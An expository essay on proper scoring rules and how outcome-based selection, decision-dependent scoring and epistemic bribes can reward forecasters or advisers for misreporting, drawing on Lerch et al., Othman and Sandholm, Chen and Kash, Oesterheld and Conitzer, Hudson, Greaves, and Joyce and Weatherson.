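The extremist's squared error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but about a quarter lower on the extreme cases. This is because a very high observation is usually due more to chance than to μ. When the observation is y, the perfect forecaster's prediction averages y/3. Observations above 1.64 average about 2.06, so her predictions for them average about 0.69, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's predictions for them average about 3.19, which is 1.1 too high.

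A forecaster can win on the extreme cases without knowing μ. Someone who always predicted 2.06 would have a mean squared error of about 0.14 on those cases and about 5.2 on all cases.

Lerch and colleagues also varied how much of the variance is due to chance. When μ determines most of the observation, the perfect forecaster beats the extremist even on extreme cases, so they associate the dilemma with events that are hard to predict. The extremist has the lower squared error on those cases only if chance accounts for more than about 61% of the variance, but this threshold depends on the size of her bias. Even if chance accounts for only 10%, adding 0.2 to every honest prediction lowers the squared error on the extreme cases.

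There is some evidence of the same pattern among real forecasters. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang, which found that forecasters in the *Wall Street Journal*'s economic survey who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. They also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts who received more media attention made less accurate predictions. Correctly predicting a single crisis is weak evidence of skill, though neither finding shows that a particular economist who did so was merely lucky.

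### The best report when the outcome decides what is scored

The extremist's advantage doesn't come from using squared error on a single predicted number. It would arise under any proper scoring rule, as the yes/no case shows. Suppose a newspaper reviews every forecast of an event that happened, but only a fraction r of the forecasts of events that didn't. A forecaster with credence p who reports c has an expected penalty of

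p · s(c, 1) + (1 − p)r · s(c, 0).

Dividing this by p + (1 − p)r doesn't change which report is best, because that quantity doesn't depend on c. The result is

q · s(c, 1) + (1 − q) · s(c, 0), where q = p / (p + (1 − p)r).

This is the expected penalty of someone whose credence is q, so if the rule is strictly proper, the best report is q. This differs from p unless r is 1 or the forecaster is certain. The best report under standardised scores follows the same formula, with w₁ = 1 and w₀ = r.

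For example, if r is 0.25, a forecaster with a credence of 20% should report 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%. Among the forecasts that the newspaper reviews, an honest 20% gets an average Brier penalty of 0.34, while a report of 50% gets 0.25. In terms of odds, the best report multiplies the honest odds by 1/r:

| Honest credence | Best report if r = 1 | If r = 0.25 | If r = 0.05 | If r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
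| 5% | 5% | 17% | 51% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

When r is 1, selection doesn't depend on the outcome, as with a random sample. When r is 0, the newspaper reviews only events that happened, so a forecaster who always says an event is certain to happen gets a perfect score.

The number q is the forecaster's credence that the event happens, given that the newspaper reviews the forecast. So the rule is still proper, but for a different question from the one she was asked. A forecaster who doesn't know about the selection has no reason to misreport her credence, but she will score worse than someone who exaggerates the event's probability. Question sets for AI models can create the same problem if their builders filter the questions by how they resolved.

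Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proved the general result, which also covers quantities such as rainfall or inflation. Let S₀(F, y) be a strictly proper penalty for a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y, and multiply it by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the forecaster's own distribution has density g, her expected penalty is

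∫ w(y) g(y) S₀(F, y) dy = W ∫ f*(y) S₀(F, y) dy,

where W = ∫ w(z) g(z) dz and f*(y) = w(y) g(y)/W.

Dividing by W makes f* a probability density, so the right-hand side is W times the expected penalty of someone who believes f*. Since S₀ is strictly proper, the best report is f*, which is the forecaster's honest distribution g multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to 1. It equals g only if the weight is the same for every outcome the forecaster thinks possible.

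Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a dry day, 15% to light rain and 5% to a storm, and the organiser counts stormy days ten times as much as the others. Multiplying her probabilities by the weights gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.50, which sum to 1.45. Dividing each by that sum gives her best report, which is about 55%, 10% and 34%.

Scoring only the extreme cases means giving them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The other cases still count as zeros in the average, but this scales every forecaster's average by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The best report then gives ordinary outcomes zero probability. In the simulation, a perfect forecaster who knows that μ is 0 believes the observation has about a 2% chance of exceeding 1.64, but if she is scored only when it does, her best report is 100%.

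### Selecting by information available beforehand

An organiser can still focus on dangerous situations without rewarding exaggeration if she selects them using only what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. Suppose she scores rain forecasts only on days when the previous evening's air pressure was low, and the forecaster had seen the reading. Each of those days has a weight of 1 whether or not it rains, so an honest report is best. The scoring doesn't constrain forecasts for the other days.

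Selection can reward a forecaster for misreporting her belief even if the organiser selects before the outcome. Suppose that in the morning she thinks there is a 20% chance of rain that day, and the organiser scores only days with dark clouds at noon. If these clouds appear on every rainy day and a quarter of dry days, her best report is again 50%. Rain is more likely on days with these clouds, which her morning estimate didn't take into account.

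Lerch and colleagues explain the difference with a framework that Murphy and Winkler published in 1987. One can group cases by forecast and look at the outcomes, or group them by outcome and look at the forecasts. Grouping by outcome can make an ideal forecast look biased. In the simulation, when the perfect forecaster predicts 1, the observations average 1, as they should. But when the observation is 1, her predictions average 1/3, even though she made no error that she could have corrected.

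Lerch and colleagues regard grouping by forecast as unproblematic. This is right for checking the calibration of forecasts already made honestly. But forecasters who know that an evaluator will drop some answers without penalty can still gain by changing their reports, as with the dropped middling credences.

### The continuous ranked probability score

To emphasise extreme outcomes without selecting them, it helps to split the forecast of a quantity into yes/no questions. Write F(z) for the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of at most z. For each threshold z, "will the outcome be at most z?" is a yes/no question with a Brier penalty. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up these penalties over every threshold:

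CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to zero growth, 50% to growth of 1% and 30% to growth of 2%. She therefore gives 0.2 to "at most z" for thresholds from 0 up to 1, and 0.7 for thresholds from 1 up to 2.

| Actual growth | Penalty from thresholds between 0 and 1 | Penalty from thresholds between 1 and 2 | CRPS |
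|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The score is proper because each of the Brier penalties is proper. If a forecaster predicts a single number with certainty, the score equals the distance between that number and the outcome. It also rewards probability placed near the outcome, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the probability density at the outcome itself.

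### Proper scores that emphasise extremes

The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the penalty at each threshold by a weight w(z). *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) credits it to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and to Gneiting and Ranjan. The organiser fixes the weight for each threshold in advance, so the weights don't change with the outcome. If the organiser gives weight only to the thresholds between 1 and 2 in the growth example, the third column of the table gives the penalty. This penalty applies whatever growth turns out to be, and the forecaster does best by honestly reporting 0.7.

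In the simulation, the extremist's warnings therefore count against her on ordinary days too. If μ is 0, she forecasts an 85% chance of an observation above 1.64. If the observation falls below 1.64, the penalty at that threshold is about 0.73. The table compares the ordinary CRPS, the CRPS on extreme cases alone, and the CRPS with weight only on thresholds of at least 1.64.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only cases above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
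|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The weighted score ranks the extremist last but gives the other two forecasters nearly the same score. It is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score. A fixed list with unscored propositions has the same weakness. A smooth weight that is small but positive below the threshold avoids this problem.

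Another method keeps the weight on the outcome but adjusts the forecast to compensate. Outcome weights reward a forecaster for reweighting her honest distribution, so the organiser can do that reweighting for her before computing the penalty. In the yes/no case with r = 0.25, the organiser would convert a report of 20% into 50% and score that, so the forecaster would no longer gain by exaggerating. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) describes a version of the CRPS that works this way, which Holzmann and Klar proposed in 2017.

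If ordinary outcomes have a weight of zero, however, this method tests only how the forecaster divided her probability among the extreme outcomes, not how likely she thought an extreme outcome was. As *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains, Holzmann and Klar suggest adding a strictly proper penalty for the question of whether an extreme event occurs. The organiser must score that question every time.

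The censored likelihood score, a logarithmic rule by Diks and colleagues, applies to both extreme and ordinary outcomes. If the outcome is extreme, the penalty is the usual logarithmic one. If it is ordinary, the penalty is −ln(1 − P), where P is the probability the forecaster gave to an extreme outcome. On a day without a storm, a forecaster who gave a storm a 5% chance gets a penalty of 0.05, and one who gave it a 50% chance gets 0.69.

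These methods need a full probability distribution. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to put proper emphasis on extremes when forecasters give only a single number. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since proposed one, which also weights regions of the variable's range.

### Forecasts of US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues then compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011. Two of the models predict each variable from its own past values. The other two use the past values of growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. In each pair, one model has fixed coefficients and volatility, while in the other these change over time.

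They also scored the models only on quarters with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, to imitate a public that notices only bad news. About a tenth of the quarters, roughly eleven, meet each condition. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts one quarter ahead.

| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, low quarters only | Growth, threshold-weighted | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, high quarters only | Inflation, threshold-weighted |
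|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Own past, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Four variables, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.026 |
| Four variables, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

Over all quarters, the model that predicts a variable from its own past with changing coefficients does best for both growth and inflation. In the extreme quarters, the fixed-coefficient version narrowly beats it for growth, and the fixed four-variable model moves from last place to first for inflation. Lerch and colleagues write that the fixed own-past model is best for inflation too, but their figures put the fixed four-variable model ahead in three of four comparisons. With threshold weights, the own-past model with changing coefficients is again best for both variables.

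The restricted scores also make all four models look better at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. This is implausible, since the shorter forecasts use more recent data, and Lerch and colleagues treat it as another sign of the dilemma. The study is less conclusive than the simulation because nobody knows the true distribution of growth or inflation, and eleven quarters is a very small sample. But it shows that selecting by outcome can change the ranking of models that economists use.

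### Does weighting help to find the better forecaster?

Lerch and colleagues have reservations about weighted scores, even though these are proper. Propriety concerns the expected penalty, but an evaluator must judge which of two forecasts is better from a limited number of observations. One option is a Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between the forecasts' scores by an estimate of its sampling error. With threshold weights, the differences between the US models were generally less statistically significant than with the ordinary CRPS.

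The Neyman–Pearson lemma partly explains why weighting may not help. Suppose one of two forecast distributions, with densities f₀ and f₁, is the true one. For a given rate of false alarms, the most powerful test multiplies the ratios f₁(y)/f₀(y) over all observations and checks whether the product is large. The logarithm of this product is the difference between the two forecasts' total unweighted logarithmic penalties. So a test based on the ordinary logarithmic score should come close to the best possible, even if the evaluator cares mainly about extremes. In a simulation that compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, this test was much more powerful than the weighted ones when the threshold was far out in the tail.

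The lemma doesn't apply when neither forecast exactly matches the true distribution, so Lerch and colleagues designed another experiment to favour weighting. The two forecasts differed only for positive outcomes, and each test had 100 observations. When the true distribution had a light tail, two of the three weighted scores did better as the threshold rose. When it had a heavy tail, the weighted tests eventually stopped favouring the better forecast, and two of them increasingly favoured the worse one.

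This happens because few or no observations exceed a high threshold. If none do, the forecast that gave extremes the lower probability gets the better score. Suppose a crash has a 2% chance each year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a crash, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score. The first forecaster still has the better expected score, but this could take decades to show.

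Lerch and colleagues conclude that arguably the only remedy for the dilemma is to consider all available cases. They still think weighted scores are useful for seeing which model does best in a particular region of outcomes, and perhaps for combining models. A later working paper, *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, reports more encouraging results for testing. Its method, like the censored likelihood score, keeps the total probability a forecast gives to ordinary outcomes, and the paper reports that this extra information makes tests focused on a region more powerful.

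## An adviser scored only on the option that is chosen

When the public reviews forecasts only after a disaster, the outcome determines which forecasts are scored. The forecasts themselves can also determine this. Suppose a client must choose between two options, A and B, and asks an adviser how likely each is to succeed. The adviser believes A has a 60% chance of succeeding and B has a 10% chance. The client takes whichever option has the higher reported chance, sees whether it succeeds, and scores his report on it with a Brier penalty. She can't score his other report because nobody will find out whether the other option would have succeeded.

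If the adviser is honest, the client takes A and he expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he instead gives A a 5% chance of success and reports B honestly, she takes B and his expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. His expected score improves because she never tries A, so his false report is never scored. The lie changes only which option she tries, but that lowers her chance of success from 60% to 10%.

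Write p for the better option's chance and q for the worse one's. By steering the client to the worse option, the adviser lowers his expected penalty by

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q).

An adviser gains by lying when the two chances add up to less than 1. One who believes the chances are 90% and 70% has no reason to lie, but one who believes they are 40% and 5% does. So the client gets the worst advice when her prospects are poor, which may be when the choice matters most.

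### Othman and Sandholm's problem

Othman and Sandholm analysed this conflict in 2010. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes their model, in which each option can turn out well or badly and an expert reports every option's chance of success. A decision rule, which the expert knows in advance, selects an option based on these reports. Othman and Sandholm concentrated on the rule that selects the option with the highest reported chance of success.

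*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts one of their examples, which uses the logarithmic rule. The two options have 50% and 25% chances of success. An honest expert expects a penalty of 0.69. If he instead reports the first option's chance as 20%, the client takes the second option and his expected penalty falls to 0.56.

Any other strictly proper rule that treats success and failure alike has the same fault. Under such a rule, the expected penalty for an honest report is a strictly concave function of the chance of success, symmetric around one half. The penalty is therefore lower at 10% than at 60%, so the adviser in the first example still gains by steering the client to B.

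Othman and Sandholm also proved that no rule is strictly proper if the client's choice is a fixed function of the reports. As long as the reported chance for A is higher than for B, the client takes A, and the adviser's penalty is the same whether he reports 20% or 50% for B. Othman and Sandholm therefore settled for a weaker standard, which they called quasi-strict propriety. In the version that Chen and Kash use, honesty must be among the adviser's best policies, and he must do strictly worse if he lies about an option that the client might take given his report. Rules that treat success and failure alike don't meet even this standard when the client takes the option with the highest report.

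### Dividing the penalty by the chance of selection

The client can make complete honesty the adviser's best policy if she sometimes takes the option that looks worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that she must give every option some positive chance of being chosen, and can then divide the adviser's penalty by the chance she gave the option she took.

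To see why this works, write pᵢ for the adviser's credence that option i would succeed, cᵢ for his report, and φᵢ for the client's chance of taking option i after she has seen all the reports. His expected penalty is

Σ φᵢ · (1/φᵢ) · [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (cᵢ − pᵢ)²] = Σ [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (cᵢ − pᵢ)²].

The chances cancel, even though they depend on what he reports, so he expects the same penalty as if the client could try every option and score every report. He therefore does best by setting each cᵢ equal to pᵢ.

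Suppose the client takes the option with the higher report 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

| | Honest reports | A reported at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Client's chance of taking A | 90% | 10% |
| Client's chance of success | 55% | 15% |
| Expected penalty without division | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Expected penalty with division | 0.33 | 0.6325 |

With division, the lie adds (0.05 − 0.60)² = 0.3025 to the adviser's expected penalty. It would add the same amount if the client took the less promising option 1% or 40% of the time.

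The third row shows that random choice without division isn't enough. An organiser who draws questions at random can skip the division because the chance of drawing each question doesn't depend on the reports, but here the adviser's lie makes a test of A less likely. Without division, the client in this example would have to take the option with the lower report about 32% of the time before honesty became the adviser's best policy.

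Every option needs a positive chance of being chosen because the adviser could otherwise say anything about an excluded option. Chen and colleagues prove this by comparing two experts who disagree only about an option that the client will never take. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both. When the client consults a single expert, some rules let her exclude an option after certain reports. But she must still give every option a chance after other reports arbitrarily close to each of those, so Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has much practical use.

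### Traders who steer a market

The same division works when several people advise the client through a market. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders take turns revising a public forecast for each option. The client acts on the final forecasts and pays each trader for how much their revision improved the forecast. She cancels payments for options she didn't take.

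Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she expects to earn nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. (The payments here add the Brier penalties for "profit" and "loss".) The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

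A false forecast can also persist. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, a trader believes that two options have chances of 80% and 75%, while the market's forecasts are 80% and 30%. If she corrects the second forecast to 75%, the client takes the first option and pays her nothing, because she has not changed that option's forecast. So she raises the second forecast to 81%, and the client takes the second option and pays her for improving its forecast. A later trader with the same beliefs has no reason to lower the forecast to 75%, since the client would then take the first option and pay the trader nothing.

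If the company divides each payment by the probability of choosing the option it took, the trader in the energy example expects to earn her 2/9 for correcting solar, whichever option the company is likely to choose. Lying about wind would cost her 0.32. This removes the incentive to lie for traders who consider only the payment for their current forecast, but someone who can trade again later may still mislead the others and then profit from correcting them.

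### What random choice costs

The first drawback is that the client must sometimes take an option she expects to fail. She can make this rare, but rare choices carry very large penalties. The table assumes the adviser reports honestly.

| Chance of taking B | Client's chance of success | Penalty if she takes B and it succeeds | Standard deviation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 1.62 | 0.40 |
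| 10% | 55% | 8.1 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 81 | 2.56 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 810 | 8.10 |

The adviser's expected penalty is 0.33 in every row. But if the client takes the less promising option only 1% of the time, the penalty from a single decision is weak evidence of whether the adviser is honest. When an adviser reports A at 5%, 89% of the time the client takes B, it fails, and the adviser's penalty is about 0.01. An honest adviser's penalty is never below 0.16. The dishonest adviser still has the worse expected score, because in 0.6% of cases the client takes A, it succeeds, and his penalty is about 90.

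The proof assumes that the adviser is risk-neutral (he cares only about his average penalty) and can pay any penalty, however large. Suppose he can't pay more than 10. When the less promising option has a 1% chance of being chosen, his expected penalty is about 0.26 if he is honest and 0.15 if he reports A at 5%, so lying is profitable again.

Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance mechanism that moves the risk from the market's creator to a risk-neutral third party. The noise also matters less if the client makes many similar decisions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulate agents that learn from strictly proper scores of this kind in contextual bandit problems, where a system repeatedly sees some information, chooses one option and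 learns the result of that option alone.

Chen and Kash give a strictly proper rule with much smaller payments. The client takes each option with a chance proportional to its report. She pays the adviser twice the sum of his reports if the option succeeds, and charges him the sum of their squares in any case. With two options his expected reward is

2c_A·p_A + 2c_B·p_B − c_A² − c_B²,

which is highest when both reports are honest. In the example he gains 1.03 after a success and loses 0.37 after a failure. But the client takes B one time in seven, and her chance of success is about 53%. The rule also fails as the basis for a market. If the market gives two options 80% and 70%, a trader who agrees with both forecasts does best by moving both to 75%, which leaves the client unable to tell which option is better.

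The adviser also may not believe that the client will take B after he has told her it will probably fail, since she has no reason to go through with it once she has his reports. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad option and may not know the exact chances they would give each one. In machine learning, very small chances require very large amounts of training data. Chen and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that the client needn't fix the chances in advance. The adviser only has to believe that she will give every option some chance and divide his score by the chance she gave the option she takes.

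### Paying the adviser in shares

A client who won't deliberately take a bad option can change what she pays the adviser for. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends one option and predicts its outcome. The client always follows the recommendation and knows her utility for each outcome.

They show why she shouldn't simply apply the Brier rule to his prediction. Suppose the best option is equally likely to lead to any of ten outcomes, while another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under their version of the rule, where higher is better, an honest adviser expects a score of 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

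The simplest payment that keeps the adviser's recommendation honest is a fixed share of the client's gains, since he then earns the most when she does. But this gives him no reason to tell her how large the gains are likely to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the payments that keep recommendations honest all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project. If she sells them at a rising price, he buys until the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth, so the number he buys reveals his estimate.

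Suppose a share in a project pays 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, by 0.5 for each share bought. The adviser thinks project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. If he recommends A, he buys until the price reaches 0.6, which gets him 1.2 shares for a total of 0.36. He expects them to pay 0.72, for a profit of 0.36. If he recommends B, he stops at a price of 0.1, having bought 0.2 shares for 0.01, and expects a profit of only 0.01. He therefore recommends A, and the price at which he stops reveals that he gives it a 60% chance.

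An adviser whose purchases reveal a chance c earns 2c − c² after a success and loses c² after a failure. Othman and Sandholm had already found this rule for projects with two outcomes. Subtracting the profit from 1 gives a penalty of (1 − c)² after a success and 1 + c² after a failure, which is the Brier penalty plus an extra 1 for failure. The expected penalty is 0.64 for recommending A and 0.99 for recommending B. A smaller extra penalty could favor the worse option. If it were 0.5, an adviser choosing between chances of 25% and 10% would expect a total penalty of 0.56 for recommending the better option and 0.54 for the worse one.

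The client gives up information about the other options. She learns that the adviser thinks B is no better than A, but not whether he gives it 10% or 59%. If A becomes unavailable, or B turns out to be much cheaper than he assumed, she has to ask again.

If there are more than two possible outcomes, she also loses information about the option she takes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that she can give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal that option's expected utility but not, for example, its variance or the chance of a particular outcome. Suppose one option yields 50 for certain and another yields 0 or 100 with equal chances. The client values them equally, but if she pays a bonus for accurate predictions, the adviser prefers to recommend the certain one. He would still recommend it if the gamble were very slightly better, even though the gamble would then be her best option. Giving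 him more shares reduces how much better the gamble can be before he recommends it, but never to zero. However, if the bonus is small compared with his shares, he will only recommend options that are nearly as good as the best, and some clients might accept that in return for a fuller prediction.

Paying in shares also requires the client to state her utility for every outcome. This is easy for a company that wants profit, but Hudson objects that it is often difficult in other settings. He adds that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or her ability to report it honestly.

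### Competing advisers

Hudson's own proposal is meant for AI systems that people use only to make predictions. It requires at least two of them, but no stated utility or random choice. Each adviser is scored by its penalty on the chosen option minus the average penalty of the others. The client believes the most favourable report about each option and chooses the option that then looks best.

Suppose two advisers both know that A has a 60% chance and B a 10% chance. If both are honest, their penalties cancel and each scores zero. If one reports A at 5%, the client believes the other and takes A, and the liar's net penalty is 0.3025. If both report A at 5%, the client takes B and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.3025 by telling the truth about A. An adviser can't gain by exaggerating B's chances either, because the client would take B and the other adviser's report on it would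 be more accurate. Steering the client to a more predictable option doesn't help, because it lowers both advisers' penalties equally.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best option and all the advisers are honest about it. In a toy environment, training on this objective also improved accuracy and the client's results. The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true chances. Reports about untaken options still aren't scored, although a large error in one gives a rival adviser a reason to get the client to take that option. The client could test those reports by taking an option the advisers disagree about whenever there is one. Honesty about every option is then the only equilibrium, but only if all the advisers know the true chances. Otherwise they can disagree honestly. If they agreed on 60% for A but gave B 10% and 12%, the client would have to take B even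 though every adviser rated A higher.

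## A believer who gains accuracy by giving up one evident truth

A dishonest adviser gains because the client never scores his false report. In a case the philosopher Hilary Greaves published in 2013, a believer gains from a false belief even though it counts in full against her. Emily is walking in a garden where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and the more she doubts that the first child is there, the more likely each of them is to come out to play. If her credence that the child is there is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out, so all ten will certainly come out if x is 0, and each has an even chance if x is 1.

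| | Emily believes her eyes | Emily denies the first child |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the first child is there | 1 | 0 |
| Credence that each of the others will come out | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier penalty for the first child | 0 | 1 |
| Total Brier penalty for the other ten | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 |

Philosophers call such an offer an epistemic bribe ("epistemic" means "about knowledge and belief"). Emily can see the child, so it seems irrational for her to believe that nobody is there. But if the best credences are the most accurate ones overall, it is hard to explain why she shouldn't believe it.

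### How many children it takes

Suppose there are n children in the summerhouse, and Emily's credence in each of them coming out matches the chance. If she has credence x in the first child, her expected total penalty is

(1 − x)² + n · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + (n/4 − 1)(2x − x²).

The factor 2x − x² rises from 0 to 1 as x does. The total is therefore lowest when Emily is certain that the first child is there if there are fewer than four other children, and when she is certain that the first child isn't there if there are more than four. With exactly four, the total is 1 whatever her credence.

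If nobody scored the proposition about the first child, only the second term would remain. Emily would then not be penalized for the false belief, and a single child in the summerhouse would be enough to make it worthwhile. An error about another proposition of weight zero can leave the score unchanged, but this one improves it.

The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for a credence of 0 in a truth, so Emily would not lower her credence to 0 under it. With ten children, she would do best with a credence of about 6% in the child she can see, for an expected total penalty of about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she were certain that the child was there.

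### The assumption that fails

Both rules are strictly proper, but the proof assumes that the chance p of each event is fixed. Under that assumption, no report can change the p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier penalty. But Emily's credence in the first child changes p for the other ten, and by denying what she sees, she reduces p(1 − p) from 0.25 to zero for each of them.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, trace the assumption to Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory. His theory applies only if the probabilities of the possible states of the world don't depend on what the person does. Otherwise it gives absurd advice. Suppose you are deciding whether to turn on the oven for dinner. Whether you end up well fed or hungry, you would rather not have paid for gas. It seems to follow that you should leave the oven off, but only because the argument ignores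 the oven's effect on whether you eat.

### Berker's ban on trade-offs

Selim Berker, another philosopher, thinks Emily's mistake is to trade accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about others. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) quote him in *Accuracy and the Imps* as saying that a belief's epistemic status does not depend on whether it helps someone to have true beliefs about other propositions. He calls this the "separateness of propositions" and compares the trade to harming one person for the greater good of others.

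Joyce and Weatherson object that this would also rule out good advice. In their example, a forecaster called Bojan has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. If he raises both to 0.5, his average Brier penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.25 whatever the weather, but his credence in the false proposition moves further from the truth. If trade-offs are always illicit, Bojan can refuse to become coherent, since that would make one credence worse to improve the pair. Joyce and Weatherson suspect that every argument for coherent credences would fail in the same way, because all of them rely on defects in a set of credences taken together.

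Berker could answer that rain and no rain aren't relevantly separate, since any evidence for one is evidence against the other. But seeing a child on the grass is no evidence about whether the others will come out. A ban on trade-offs between unrelated propositions would still rule out Emily's, though it would be narrower than the principle Berker states.

Even the full ban doesn't cover every troubling case. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* describes one of Berker's own, in which a patient will recover from an illness if she believes she will, although 80% of people with that illness don't recover. Intuitively, she isn't required to believe it. Yet she would sacrifice no other proposition by believing it, so the problem can't be a trade-off. Her case resembles Emily's in that her belief affects what is true.

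### Scoring every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson accept trade-offs but argue that this one is bad, and that it looks good only because Greaves counts just eleven propositions. Someone who is certain that the first child isn't there must also reject many other truths. For example, Emily's honest credence that the first child is there if and only if the second comes out is 0.5. If she takes the bribe, this proposition is certain to be true, but her credence in it falls to 0.

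They therefore score every proposition that anyone can build from the original eleven. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are out, and each proposition corresponds to a set of these descriptions, which makes 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions. Joyce and Weatherson prove that a coherent person's average Brier penalty over all of them is

¼ Σ (cₛ − vₛ)²,

where cₛ is the credence in description s, vₛ is its truth-value, and the sum covers only the 2,048 descriptions.

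If Emily is honest, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 descriptions that include the first child. The sum is then 1023/1024, and her average penalty is just under 0.25. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of one false description and gives the true one no credence. The sum is then 2, and her average penalty is 0.5, the worst possible for a coherent person. She is completely wrong about half of all propositions, those that are true under one of these two descriptions and false under the other.

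More children wouldn't help, because with n of them in the summerhouse, the average penalty for honesty is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/4, which is always below 0.25, while the penalty for the bribe is still 0.5.

Joyce and Weatherson extend the result to other proper additive rules that are truth-directed, extensional and negation-symmetric. Their printed proof wrongly assumes that an honest person has credence 0 in every falsehood. Honest Emily has credence 0.5 that the second child will stay inside, even if that turns out to be false. The theorem is still true, and it can be proved with a short argument.

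Since the list includes every negation, we can score each truth together with its negation. Let t(b) be their total penalty when the credence in the truth is b. After the bribe, Emily is certain of half the truths and certain that the other half are false, so her average is t(0)/2. Before the bribe, each truth can be paired with the truth that includes the true description and all the descriptions the first leaves out. Her credences in the two add up to slightly more than 1, so their combined penalty is less than t(b) + t(1 − b). That sum is twice the expected penalty for reporting b for heads and 1 − b for tails on a fair coin. Under a proper rule, the expected penalty is highest when the report is certain, so the combined penalty is less than t(0), and her average before the bribe is less than t(0)/2.

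### A smaller bribe still works

The theorem covers only bribes that require certainty in a false complete description. In Greaves's garden, Emily can also lower her credence partway. The table assumes that her credences about the other children match the chances and that she treats all eleven propositions as independent.

| Credence that the first child is there | Expected total over eleven propositions | Expected average over all propositions |
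|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2498 |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.2485 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the broader measure, Emily does best with a credence of about 0.4 that the child she can plainly see is there. The gain over honesty is tiny, but it still gives her a reason to give up an evident truth, so scoring everything only limits how far she should lower her credence.

Joyce and Weatherson suspect that people will often be able to improve their accuracy by changing their credences against the evidence, and they give an example with a much larger gain. A woman knows that two events have chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and her credences match. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second event becomes certain to happen, and she can raise her credence in it to 1. Her expected average penalty over all the propositions she can build from the two then falls from about 0.15 to 0.05. Joyce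 and Weatherson leave open whether she should accept this bribe, and doubt that she even could. They also say the intuition against accepting it is weaker than the one against denying that there is a child on the grass.

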